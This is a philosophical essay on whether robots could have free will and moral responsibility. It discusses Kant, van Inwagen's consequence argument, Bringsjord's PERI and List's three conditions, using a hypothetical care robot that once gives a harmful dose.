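# Free will, moral responsibility and robots: whether humans are special, and whether we must build machines that help

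## The two arguments and their terms

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and her conduct that makes it fair to praise or blame her for it. On the usual view, it depends on free will, roughly a person's control over her own choices. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Western philosophers have traditionally reserved moral agency for human beings because humans can think about the consequences of an act and freely choose whether to do it. Computers challenge this view. In 1979, IBM warned on a presentation slide that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that no computer should ever make a management decision. Yet computers now make high-stakes decisions in a growing range of fields, according to *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American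 Philosophical Association).

Suppose that robots one day behave very well, perhaps better than people do. Two arguments about that prospect are easy to run together. The status argument concerns the standing of humans:

1. A being can be accountable for what it does only if it has free will.
2. Humans have free will.
3. Robots do not have free will.
4. Being accountable gives a being a higher moral status.

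Therefore humans keep a special moral status, even among robots that behave better than they do.

The obligation argument concerns what humans should do:

1. We ought to relieve suffering when we can do so at acceptable cost.
2. Robots could relieve a great deal of suffering.

Therefore we ought to build them.

A being is accountable if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it for what it has done. A being's moral status is how much, and in what way, its interests count for its own sake. An ethical robot is one that reliably behaves as morality requires, whether or not it can act for moral reasons. The first premise of the obligation argument states a duty of beneficence, which is a duty to help others, as distinct from the duty not to harm them.

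### A care robot

Suppose a care home buys a robot for a ward of frail patients. For years the robot lifts them in and out of bed, gives them their medicines and comforts them when they are frightened or in pain. Then one evening it gives one patient a harmful dose. The years of care are most relevant to the obligation argument, and the harmful dose to the status argument.

The care robot's dose has a partial precedent in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them and missed an overdose setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia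 of Philosophy, Leveson and Turner thought it was hard to blame any single person, but the possible culprits were all human. The care robot is a harder case because it decides, in some sense, what each patient gets.

### Causing harm, owing compensation, deserving blame

People use "responsible" in several senses, and some of them clearly fit the care robot. It is responsible for the evening medicines because they are its job, just as a lawyer is responsible for a client's case. It is also causally responsible for the harm. Neither point settles whether it is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect. He may well not be blameworthy for it. Young children also cause things for which it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible.

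Legal liability is distinct from blame. It serves a practical need to compensate people who suffer harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* point out. A court might order the manufacturer to pay the injured patient even if nobody at the company had acted badly, and a person who was at fault morally might owe nothing in law. An insurance scheme could settle every claim on the ward without establishing who was to blame.

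The status argument depends on the sense of moral responsibility in which a wrongdoer deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) roughly defines an agent as accountable for an act when she deserves praise for it if it goes beyond what others can reasonably expect of her, and blame if it is morally wrong. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls this kind of desert basic, meaning that she deserves the blame just because she did the act understanding its moral character, not because blaming her would deter others. Others then have a strong reason to blame her, though they may have better reasons to forgive.

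Most accounts of moral responsibility require that the agent had some causal control over the outcome, was able to know and consider what might follow, and acted freely. A nurse who poisoned a patient on purpose would ordinarily meet all three conditions. The robot contributed to the outcome, but whether it meets the knowledge condition depends on whether predicting the effect of a dose counts as knowledge. According to premise 3, it did not act freely.

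Accountability has several conditions, so free will could be necessary for it without being enough. Premises 1 and 2 therefore do not by themselves show that humans are accountable. The status argument also requires the further premise that ordinary adults meet the other conditions often enough, which few people would dispute.

A looser sense of "accountable", one that doesn't require free will, would make premise 1 false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Floridi and Sanders that an artificial agent is accountable if, at a suitable level of description, it behaves like a source of moral action, so that people can correct, modify or delete it. They compare such an agent to a dog. Accountability in this sense would not set humans apart from dogs or robots.

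### Three views of free will

Premise 1 is based on fairness. Blame brings resentment, rebuke and sometimes ostracism, and it seems unfair to treat someone that way for an action that was not up to her. Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, reject the premise, but most discussions of free will assume it. Philosophers disagree about whether "up to her" means that she could have chosen otherwise or that she was the source of the action, and many require both.

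The main threat to free will is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, and since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us either.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. In the classical version, which Hobbes and Hume defended, a person is free when no constraint prevents her from doing what she wants, and she could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. Critics give the counterexample of an agoraphobic man who would go outside if he chose to, but whose condition makes him unable to make that choice. He passes the classical test but is clearly not free to go out, so compatibilists need a better account of the ability to do otherwise.

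Libertarians, in the philosophical rather than the political sense, hold that we have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. Thomas Reid argued in 1788 that a person acts freely only if she herself causes the determination of her will. If some other being causes it, he argued, the deed belongs to that being. In the case of a robot, its designers are an obvious candidate for that other being.

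Free will sceptics hold that nobody has the free will that deserved blame would require. Some are hard determinists, who think that determinism is true and rules free will out. Others add that indeterminism would be no help, because it makes action too much a matter of chance, as PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism* sets out. (PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical work.)

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards the view that there is no free will, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

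These positions affect the status argument differently. A sceptic rejects premise 2 outright. A compatibilist can accept premise 2, but she cannot defend premise 3 merely by pointing out that a robot runs a deterministic program, since she thinks people can be free even if determinism is true. She has to name some other capacity that humans have and robots lack. A libertarian can object to the deterministic program directly, but she still needs a reason to think that human choices escape determinism and that no machine's could. So compatibilism, the most popular view among philosophers, gives premise 3 less support than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers agree current computers are not moral agents in any sense that would let us hold them morally responsible, but premise 3 has to cover future machines as well.

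### Agents, patients and the fourth premise

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and so can do right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whose interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both. An infant is a moral patient and not a moral agent: someone who neglects a baby wrongs the baby, but a baby who scratches its mother's face has done nothing wrong. (The people on the care robot's ward are patients in the medical sense and in the moral one.)

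Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), calls agents the "producers" of moral action and patients its "consumers", and argues that a being can be one without being the other. We may have duties towards chickens, for example, although they have none towards us. Robots could be the reverse. Torrance imagines machines in a hospital that make decisions about many people's health and welfare. We might want to treat these machines as having duties, even though they feel nothing and have no claim to our care. He allows that a stricter view would deny that they are agents or patients, but thinks we would still need rules for their conduct.

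This distinction shows why premise 4 is a separate claim. If premises 1 to 3 are true and humans meet the other conditions of accountability, then humans are accountable and robots are not. They therefore differ in what they can deserve for their conduct, but this difference alone does not establish whose interests count for more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a commonsense view on which infants, and people with severe cognitive impairments, have full moral status, the highest degree there is. On the usual understanding, full status brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly causing it to suffer. Nobody holds infants accountable for anything, so on the commonsense view a being can have full moral status without being morally responsible.

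Anyone who accepts premise 4 therefore has to explain how it applies to infants. If only accountable beings can have the highest status, infants have a lower one. If accountability is only one of several ways to qualify for the highest status, infants may still have it, but a robot might also qualify in another way, despite lacking free will. Defenders of premise 4 can draw on philosophical traditions, above all Kant's, which grounds the dignity of rational beings in their autonomy. But the premise needs its own argument, because proving that humans have free will would not establish it.

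### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The obligation argument has no premise about free will or accountability and requires only that robots relieve suffering. *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, distinguishes good people, who need good motives and intentions, from good acts, which can be done with no particular wish to do good. The care robot's patients were better off for being lifted gently, whether or not the robot meant to help them.

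James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. Ethical impact agents, the weakest kind, are machines whose actions have ethical consequences. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor's more serious example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks that the money is available and limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near.

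Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's fictional examples are Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He also imagines a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and must decide whom to help first.

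Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). Moor's example is the normal adult human.

The care robot could belong to any of the first three kinds. It would be an implicit ethical agent if its designers set a fixed limit on every dose, and it would come closer to being an explicit one if it could weigh a patient's refusal of a drug against the pain of going without it.

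Moor thinks it is a good question whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent, but that robot ethics can make progress without settling it. He recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, because full agents are too ambitious a goal for now and implicit ones are not ambitious enough. He argues that machines were already becoming more autonomous, including some used in wars near civilians, and that somebody would have to give them more ethical capacity. In 2009 he still called a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic, but the research had begun. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), Anderson and Anderson argued for machines that represent ethical principles explicitly and gave an example from research at the time. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the consequences of its actions.

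In response to the objection from free will, Moor grants for the sake of argument that people have it and robots do not, and asks why acting ethically should require it. One common answer is that humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest, but a designer could build a robot to resist both, and it might then be more like an angel than we are. A chess program can play championship chess without free will, because what counts is that it makes the right moves. The analogy holds for conduct but not for desert, since a program can win a game without earning the credit that a human champion earns, and a robot could likewise care for people well without deserving praise. The obligation argument does not require that robots deserve praise.

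The obligation argument does require robots to be competent. Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lack common sense, on which ethics heavily depends, and he expected robots to do well enough only in a limited set of situations. He also thought that competence does not always give a machine the right to decide. A robot might be good at choosing someone's next meal, but that person could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. Both points affect whether a robot helps "at acceptable cost", as the obligation argument requires. The harmful dose counts against the care robot whether or not the robot is to blame for it, and so does any choice the robot takes away from the people on the ward.

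## The view that only humans are free and accountable

Two main groups defend premises 1 to 3 of the status argument. Kantians hold that only a being that gives itself the moral law can act morally. Libertarians hold that nobody can be accountable for an act that the distant past had already settled. Both groups think that a programmed machine lacks something accountability requires, but they differ on what that is.

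### Acting from duty

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that an action's moral worth depends on the will behind it, not on its results. One of his examples is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The merchant does what duty requires, but perhaps only because a reputation for honesty brings in customers. If so, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and his honesty has no moral worth.

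Kant takes the same line on kindness. He thinks people who help others because they enjoy making them happy deserve praise and encouragement, but that their help has no moral worth either. He then imagines that such a man loses his sympathy through grief but still helps, simply because he ought to. Kant thinks the man's help has moral worth only in this second case. One reason for this view, which many readers find harsh, is that sympathy leads to the right act only when circumstances happen to be favourable. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone whose sympathy moves him to help a stranger struggling with a heavy load, late at night, at the back door of an art museum. The stranger might be a thief, so a person acting from duty would first ask what the stranger was doing there.

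The care robot is gentle for years, and everything it does accords with duty. For Kant, though, an act has moral worth only if it is done from duty, that is, because it is right. If the robot is gentle only because its designers built it that way, rightness was never its reason for lifting a patient, and it would have pursued a cruel goal just as reliably had they given it one. Its acts would then have no moral worth, however long its perfect record.

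### Autonomy and dignity

To act from duty, an agent needs a principle that does not depend on what the agent wants. Kant calls an imperative hypothetical if it applies only to people with a certain goal, as in "If you want customers, be honest", and categorical if it applies whatever their goals are. He tests a maxim, the principle behind a proposed action, by asking whether you could will that everyone act on it. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and his promise would no longer get him the money.

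Anyone who applies this test uses her own reason to find out what the law is. Kant calls this autonomy, the capacity of a will to be a law to itself. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the principle comes from something else, such as a desire or another person's command. A will that outside causes always controlled could not govern itself, so Kant concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that impulses determine what other animals do, whereas humans feel impulses but can act against them. He also thinks that "ought" makes sense only if humans have this ability, because saying that something ought to have happened, although it did not, implies that it could have.

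Kant also grounds dignity in autonomy. In the *Groundwork*, he writes that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. His examples of things with a market price are skill and diligence in work. A care robot has both, and the home could exchange it for a better model and lose nothing. Kant attributes dignity to beings with the capacity for morality, however they use it, so a cruel nurse keeps her dignity and a robot cannot earn any by behaving better than she does. In *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism* (2024), Hanna quotes a 1784 essay in which Kant wrote that governments would profit from treating the human being, "who is now more than a machine", in keeping with his dignity. Whether dignity makes humans count for more than other beings is discussed under premise 4.

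### Could anyone build a Kantian machine?

Kant wrote that the moral law holds for every being with reason and a will, not only humans, so a Kantian who accepts premise 3 has to show that robots lack reason or a will. Manna and Nath (2021) give three arguments for this in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

Their first argument concerns duty. Programmers choose a machine's commands because they expect the results to please its users, and the machine carries them out. Its principle therefore comes from outside the machine, and its good acts resemble the merchant's fixed price. Manna and Nath call such acts amoral and think "happiness provider" describes the machine better than "Kantian agent". They also say that amoral acts neither comply with duty nor violate it. This is wrong about the merchant, who does comply, but their argument does not depend on it.

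The second argument concerns the categorical imperative. Thomas Powers proposed in 2006 that Kant's ethics would suit computers because it generates rules, and computers handle rules well. Manna and Nath reply that a machine follows a rule only as an instruction for reaching some goal, so a categorical imperative becomes hypothetical as soon as someone encodes it. This reply is hasty, because the form of an instruction does not show why the machine follows it. "If you have made a promise, keep it" contains an "if", yet it is categorical in Kant's sense because it binds even people who would rather break their promises. Manna and Nath make a stronger point when they say that somebody other than the machine chose the rule.

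Their third argument is that a machine can only do what its program requires. Powers saw this as an advantage, since humans have weakness of will and a machine would act on its conclusions automatically. Manna and Nath think it disqualifies the machine, because "ought" applies only to those who could do otherwise. But Kant also described a holy will, such as God's, which necessarily acts well. He said that "ought" does not apply to such a will, but he did not consider it less good for that reason. A robot's inability to go wrong therefore cannot deprive its acts of moral worth. The relevant difference is that a holy will acts well because it recognises what is good, whereas Manna and Nath's machine has no moral understanding.

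Their conclusion is also unsteady. In one place they say that machines have not acquired the features of a Kantian agent so far, and in another that machines never could. How present programs work is evidence for the weaker claim only. The stronger one needs an argument that no artificial system could come to accept the moral law through its own reasoning. Their picture of programmers writing down each command also fits poorly with systems that learn most of their behaviour from data, though a Kantian can answer that training shapes a machine from outside just as programming does. (Ryan Tonkens raises a different Kantian worry, that creating such a machine would itself be wrong.)

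Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn apply a similar thought to weapons in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), arguing that a machine can mimic moral actions but cannot be moral. On this view, a robot soldier that spares a civilian copies only a conscientious soldier's outward behavior. They add that a program has no feelings about the seriousness of killing, and they call for a ban on autonomous robots in lethal operations. The point about feelings is not especially Kantian, since the grieving man in the *Groundwork* helps without sympathy and Kant rates his act above the cheerful man's.

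### The consequence argument

Libertarians reach premise 3 by asking what made the agent act. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* holds that whoever chooses an act freely must at least be its direct cause. The care robot might meet this condition, because a process inside it directly caused the harmful dose. Its programmers were only remote causes, as parents are of what their grown children do. To exclude the robot, a libertarian has to look at earlier causes.

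Van Inwagen's consequence argument does so. He gave its best-known version in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Take a nurse who poisons a patient. The argument uses one technical phrase, "nobody has a choice about p", which means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. It also uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** If p is necessarily true, nobody has a choice about p.
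- **Beta:** If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

Let *Past* be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, and let *Laws* be the laws of nature. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose determinism is true. Then necessarily, if *Past* and *Laws* are both true, the nurse poisons the patient.
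2. It follows by logic that, necessarily, if *Past* is true, then if *Laws* is true, she poisons him.
3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the conditional in step 2.
4. Nobody has a choice about *Past*.
5. By Beta, from steps 3 and 4, nobody has a choice about the fact that if *Laws* is true, she poisons him.
6. Nobody has a choice about *Laws*.
7. By Beta, from steps 5 and 6, nobody has a choice about whether she poisons him.

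The argument doesn't depend on the act being a poisoning, so it covers every human act. Most of the dispute is about Beta. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the two rules taken together. Suppose nobody tossed a coin, though someone could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have made sure of heads, and the same goes for tails. The rules then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way, but someone did, since she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his definition, so that nobody has a choice about a truth only if nobody could have done anything that might have made it false. Under the new definition, someone did have a choice about the coin's not landing heads, because a toss might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. Steps 4 and 6 remain plausible,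 although compatibilists dispute the argument on other grounds.

This argument seems to apply most clearly to a programmed machine. The program and the hardware take the place of the laws of nature, and the robot's starting state and sensor readings take the place of the past. The robot chose none of these, and together they determine the dose. Determinism about humans is a hypothesis about physics that may well be false, but engineers can check something close to it in an ordinary program by restoring the same state, supplying the same inputs and seeing whether the output is the same. The robot also differs from the nurse in that its designers had a choice about the program, so on Reid's view the deed would be theirs.

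*Fisher's Argument*, a page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, sets out a philosopher's reply to the claim that artificial intelligence could show how free will is possible in a deterministic universe. Fisher thinks it could not, because if causal laws explain what an agent did, there is no sense in which the agent could have done otherwise. An incompatibilist who watched a very thoughtful deterministic robot would conclude that thoughtfulness is possible without freedom.

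However, the consequence argument shows at most that free will and determinism are incompatible, which is not enough to establish premise 2. Van Inwagen argues for premise 2 from moral responsibility. He thinks it obvious that people are sometimes to blame and that blame requires free will, so he concludes that we have free will and determinism is false. Someone who is less sure that people deserve blame could instead start from determinism and conclude that we lack free will and no one is to blame.

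Libertarians can also make their case in terms of control over one's own character. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, also from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes a robot whose decisions follow thoughts that look or sound like reasons. The robot chooses, but "only because he is programmed to so choose", and he is not in ultimate control of his values or personality. It would therefore be irrational to resent him as we resent people. He is a harder case than a vending machine because he passes many everyday tests of choosing. But the standard is demanding for humans too, since nobody picks their own first values.

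### Bringsjord and the robot PERI

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, firmly denies that robots can be free, but he has long worked to make them behave ethically. His *Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us* (2008) argues against the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robots might bring about a future without humans. According to Simon's *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (2020), Bringsjord thinks we should fear what some people may do with robots, not the robots themselves.

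Bringsjord argues that robots can never have an autonomous will, because they can do only what people program them to do. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, describes how Bringsjord illustrated this with PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI could hold on to a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one, and a program written by humans determined which it did. In a second version, according to Simon, PERI did whatever a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by logic, showed to be advisable, but humans had built the prover too. The demonstration is evidence against robot freedom only for those who already think that nothing can be free while following a program.

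Sullins objects that culture, education and brain chemistry "program" humans too. If being programmed means that PERI is not a moral agent, then humans are not moral agents either, so he concludes that moral agency cannot require such a strong kind of free will. Simon defends Bringsjord by pointing out that no one chooses a child's genes one by one, whereas programmers decide explicitly what a robot can do. She also cites research finding that when one twin is depressed, the chance that the other is too is about 50% for identical twins and about 25% for fraternal twins. From this she infers that the environment does not control people the way it controls robots. This finding does not support her defense, because people have no more choice about their genes than about their surroundings. Her point about design still holds, but unintended causes can determine a person's actions as fully as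 intended ones.

Bringsjord's position also rests on rejecting computationalism, the view that a human mind is at bottom a kind of computer program. A speaker's page from Aarhus University reports his claim to have deduced by armchair reasoning that the human mind will always be superior to computing machines. In the 2008 paper he wrote that nobody had come close to specifying, in terms an outside observer could use, what it feels like to be a particular person. He also argued briefly from history that if computationalism were true, a worldwide effort begun in 1950 should have produced a machine with human cognitive powers by then, yet no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. That evidence is weaker now that ordinary chatbots hold adult conversations. But Bringsjord said at the time that his case against Joy did not depend on it, and the difficulty about subjective experience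 remains.

Robots can be dangerous even if they have no will of their own. In the slides for a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), Bringsjord warned that if robots in hospitals, police forces and armies behave immorally, they will kill us "or worse". He later told a reporter, in CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, that he worried both about people making machines do evil things and about machines doing evil things on their own. The second worry seems to conflict with his view that robots have no will, but he probably meant that a robot can do terrible harm that nobody intended.

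*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes, as a safeguard, that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. Human overseers first choose an ethical code. They might be utilitarian about doses of painkillers and follow strict rules about mercy killing. Logicians translate the code into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, required and forbidden. They add general truths about time and action, and facts about the particular workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Before each significant action, the system must prove that the code allows it. The robot must also do whatever the code requires, unless duties conflict. If the logic cannot settle a case, humans step in, using tools to examine the reasoning.

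The authors prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next time, as the care robot did when it gave a harmful dose after years of good service. But a proof depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the ward's records gave the wrong weight for the patient, the robot could prove a dangerous dose permissible. In Moor's terms, the project aims to build an explicit ethical agent, not a full one. In Kant's terms, the robot would be thoroughly heteronomous, since the purpose of the safeguard is to have humans select the robot's moral law.

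### Would randomness make a machine free?

Bringsjord denies that adding a random element to PERI's program would make it free, even if its programmers could no longer predict whether it would drop the globe. As Sullins explains, the random element, rather than a fixed program, would determine what PERI did, and PERI would still have chosen nothing. This seems right. A care robot that gave the harmful dose because of a random number would be harder to predict, but no more to blame than one that gave it because of a fixed program.

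The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose the nurse's decision was not determined, so that with exactly the same thoughts and character she might have spared the patient. Van Inwagen illustrates the difficulty in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice makes an undetermined decision about whether to lie. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets events run again, a thousand times. She lies in about half the replays and tells the truth in the rest. Anyone watching would come to think that what she did in any one replay was a matter of chance. Van Inwagen still believes that we have free will, but he admits that he cannot explain how.

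Indeterminism alone therefore cannot distinguish humans from robots. Many libertarians accept this and say, as Reid did, that the person herself causes her decision. Course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi call this agent causation, a special kind of causation in which nothing causes the person to act as she does. Alice's decision is then not random, because she settles it. Critics say that the term "agent causation" only names what needs to be explained.

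Other libertarians don't appeal to a special kind of causation. On the event-causal view, a choice is free if the agent's own reasons cause it without making it inevitable. Søvik, a philosopher at MF Norwegian School of Theology, defends such a theory and argues that even robots without consciousness could have free will in this sense. A libertarian who agrees with him accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3, at least for some possible robots.

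A libertarian who wants to keep all three premises needs another difference between humans and machines, and the usual candidate is consciousness. Hanna, for example, holds that consciousness is a form of life, so anyone who thinks that free agents must be conscious could exclude machines that are not alive. Bringsjord's view that minds are not programs would support a similar argument. But the case against robots then depends on a theory of mind and has little to do with whether the universe is deterministic.

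### Deliberating as if free

Kant answers the threat of determinism without requiring gaps in the laws of nature. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake, and a scientist tells her that the state of her brain already fixes what she will do. She still has to decide, and the news gives her no reason to decide either way. In the third section of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom. He concludes that such a being is free for practical purposes, meaning that the moral law binds it just as it would if someone had proved its freedom in theory.

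This gives premise 2 only limited support. It shows that we have to treat ourselves as free when we deliberate, but we could still be wrong. To show that we are in fact free, Kant distinguished a person as she appears in nature, where causes fix everything she does, from the same person as she is in herself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he mocked the idea that an agent is free so long as the causes of its acts lie inside it, saying this would be the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device that turned meat over a fire once wound up. Yet he also wrote there that with enough insight into a person's mind and circumstances, we could predict her conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that she was free.

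If a person can be both predictable and free, the predictability of a programmed robot does not show that it is unfree. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) draws this conclusion and allows that a machine could be a free agent even if someone who knew its program could deduce everything it did. On this account, we would need to know the machine's reasons for acting to judge its conduct, just as we do with humans.

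A robot that plans also has to consider several actions before it selects one, and it cannot predict its choice instead of deliberating, because deliberating is how it makes the choice. This may suggest that a reasoning machine must regard itself as free for the same reason the nurse must. A Kantian can reply that a machine can list options without regarding itself as free. A chess program compares thousands of moves, and nobody supposes that it sees itself as the author of any of them. The nurse, by contrast, asks what she ought to do and understands that the answer is up to her.

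The reply works for chess programs. It is less clear what would count as evidence for a robot that weighed reasons, revised its principles in light of them and called its decisions its own. The nurse knows from her own experience that she deliberates under the idea of freedom. She cannot experience her colleagues' deliberation, but she credits them with the same standpoint because they are like her and reason as she does. Anyone who will not credit the robot with that standpoint, whatever it says or does, needs a reason to think that the likeness that matters is biological.

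## The view that a robot could be free and accountable

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, denies that free will depends on biology. He applies the same test to people, animals and machines, whatever they are made of. If he is right, premise 3 of the status argument is a claim about what robots can do, and a future robot could prove it false.

### Three conditions for free will

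List starts from distinctions that courts already draw. A judge treats a planned crime as the criminal's free act, but not harm that someone does while sleepwalking. She doesn't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or chosen everything that formed his character, since nobody could pass those tests. List concludes that free will, in the sense that matters in practice, is an ordinary capacity. A being has it if and only if it meets three conditions:

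1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Causal control has a precise meaning here. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote "yes". Her intention is the difference-making cause of her action if two counterfactuals are true:

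- If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
- If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised her arm.

Both are normally true of the intention, but they are not both true of the exact state of her neurons. If a few neurons had fired slightly differently, she would still have meant to vote "yes", and her arm would still have gone up. So the intention explains the vote better than the neural details do, even though her brain gives her the intention.

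To find out whether a machine meets the conditions, List adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. We take this stance towards something when we explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as economists do with shoppers and political scientists do with voters. List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it does. Having only mindless parts doesn't disqualify a system. Dennett pointed out that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, so if mindless parts ruled out free will, people would not have it either.

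### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

List argues that a robot running a deterministic program can still have alternative possibilities, because what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Each exact state of the machine allows only one next state. But suppose the care robot represents a patient as being in pain, and aims both to relieve her and to avoid a risky dose. Many exact states of its memory could fit that description, just as many arrangements of air molecules fit the description of a room as warm. In some of those states the program will give the dose, and in others it will call a nurse. Either action is therefore possible given only what the robot believes and wants, even though its exact memory state allows only one.

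A system can therefore be deterministic at the level of its circuits and indeterministic at the level of the agent. List thinks the agent's level is the one that matters for free will, because choosing is something agents do. A defender of the consequence argument will answer that the past and the laws of nature still settle which memory state the robot is in. List can accept this but would deny that it removes the robot's options in the sense that matters for free will.

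One objection is that these options may only reflect a lack of detail. If all we know about a coin is that someone tossed it, it could land either way, but nobody thinks that the coin chooses. List can reply that a coin is not an agent and that we lose nothing by explaining its fall without mentioning goals. A harder problem is that if the same beliefs and goals can lead either to the dose or to the nurse, some detail of memory on which the robot has no view decides between them. This looks rather like the element of chance in van Inwagen's story about Alice. Causal control ensures that the robot's intention governs its movements, but it doesn't explain why the robot formed that intention rather than the other. The same difficulty arises for human brains, though, so it doesn't support the claim that humans are free and robots are not.

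Like Kant, List thinks that a choice can be both predictable and free. His friends know he dislikes alcohol, so they can predict that he won't order it in a restaurant, but what he orders is still his choice.

### Frankfurt's case

Some compatibilists avoid the problem of alternatives by arguing that responsibility doesn't require them. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic argument in 1969. In a version of his case set on the ward, a nurse decides, for reasons of her own, to poison a patient. Unknown to her, an enemy of the patient has put a device in her brain that will make her decide to do it if she shows any sign of deciding otherwise. She never does, so the device never operates. She could not have done otherwise, yet she seems as much to blame as she would have been without the device, because it played no part in what she did.

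If Frankfurt is right, a robot with a deterministic program could be responsible even if the program leaves it no alternatives at any level. List still keeps the requirement that a free agent have alternatives, because he thinks people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road. He also wants to avoid the charge that compatibilists offer only a watered-down free will, a charge the libertarian Robert Kane has made against some rival accounts.

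List discusses an example from Dennett that resembles Frankfurt's. Martin Luther, asked to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thinks that Luther acted freely although he could not have acted otherwise. List answers that Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

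That is a sensible reading of Luther, but it doesn't help with Frankfurt's nurse, because a device, not her values, has closed off her alternative. Those who think responsibility requires alternatives usually reply that she could at least have begun to decide otherwise, which would have set off the device. Philosophers still dispute whether such a small alternative could make her blameworthy.

Someone who accepts Frankfurt's argument can drop alternative possibilities from List's three conditions and keep the other two. A robot that meets all three would still qualify, so the dispute matters less for robots than it may seem. Because List requires alternative possibilities, his test for machines is stricter than many compatibilists' would be.

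### Testing the care robot

The care robot could be built in two versions. The timer robot gives each patient a fixed dose at eight o'clock and lifts her when someone presses a button. The attentive robot watches how she responds. If she winces, it lowers her, asks where it hurts and tries a different hold. If that fails, it calls a nurse.

List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to bring about, so a machine could have either without feeling anything. The attentive robot plausibly has intentional agency in this sense, because it represents the patient as being in pain and aims to get her out of bed comfortably. The timer robot's timer explains everything it does, so saying that it "believes" it is eight o'clock adds nothing to the explanation. List takes the same view of thermostats and chess computers. A rule that assigns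 one move to each position describes a chess computer just as well as saying that it chooses the best move. He would attribute free will only where treating the system as an agent gives a clearly better explanation.

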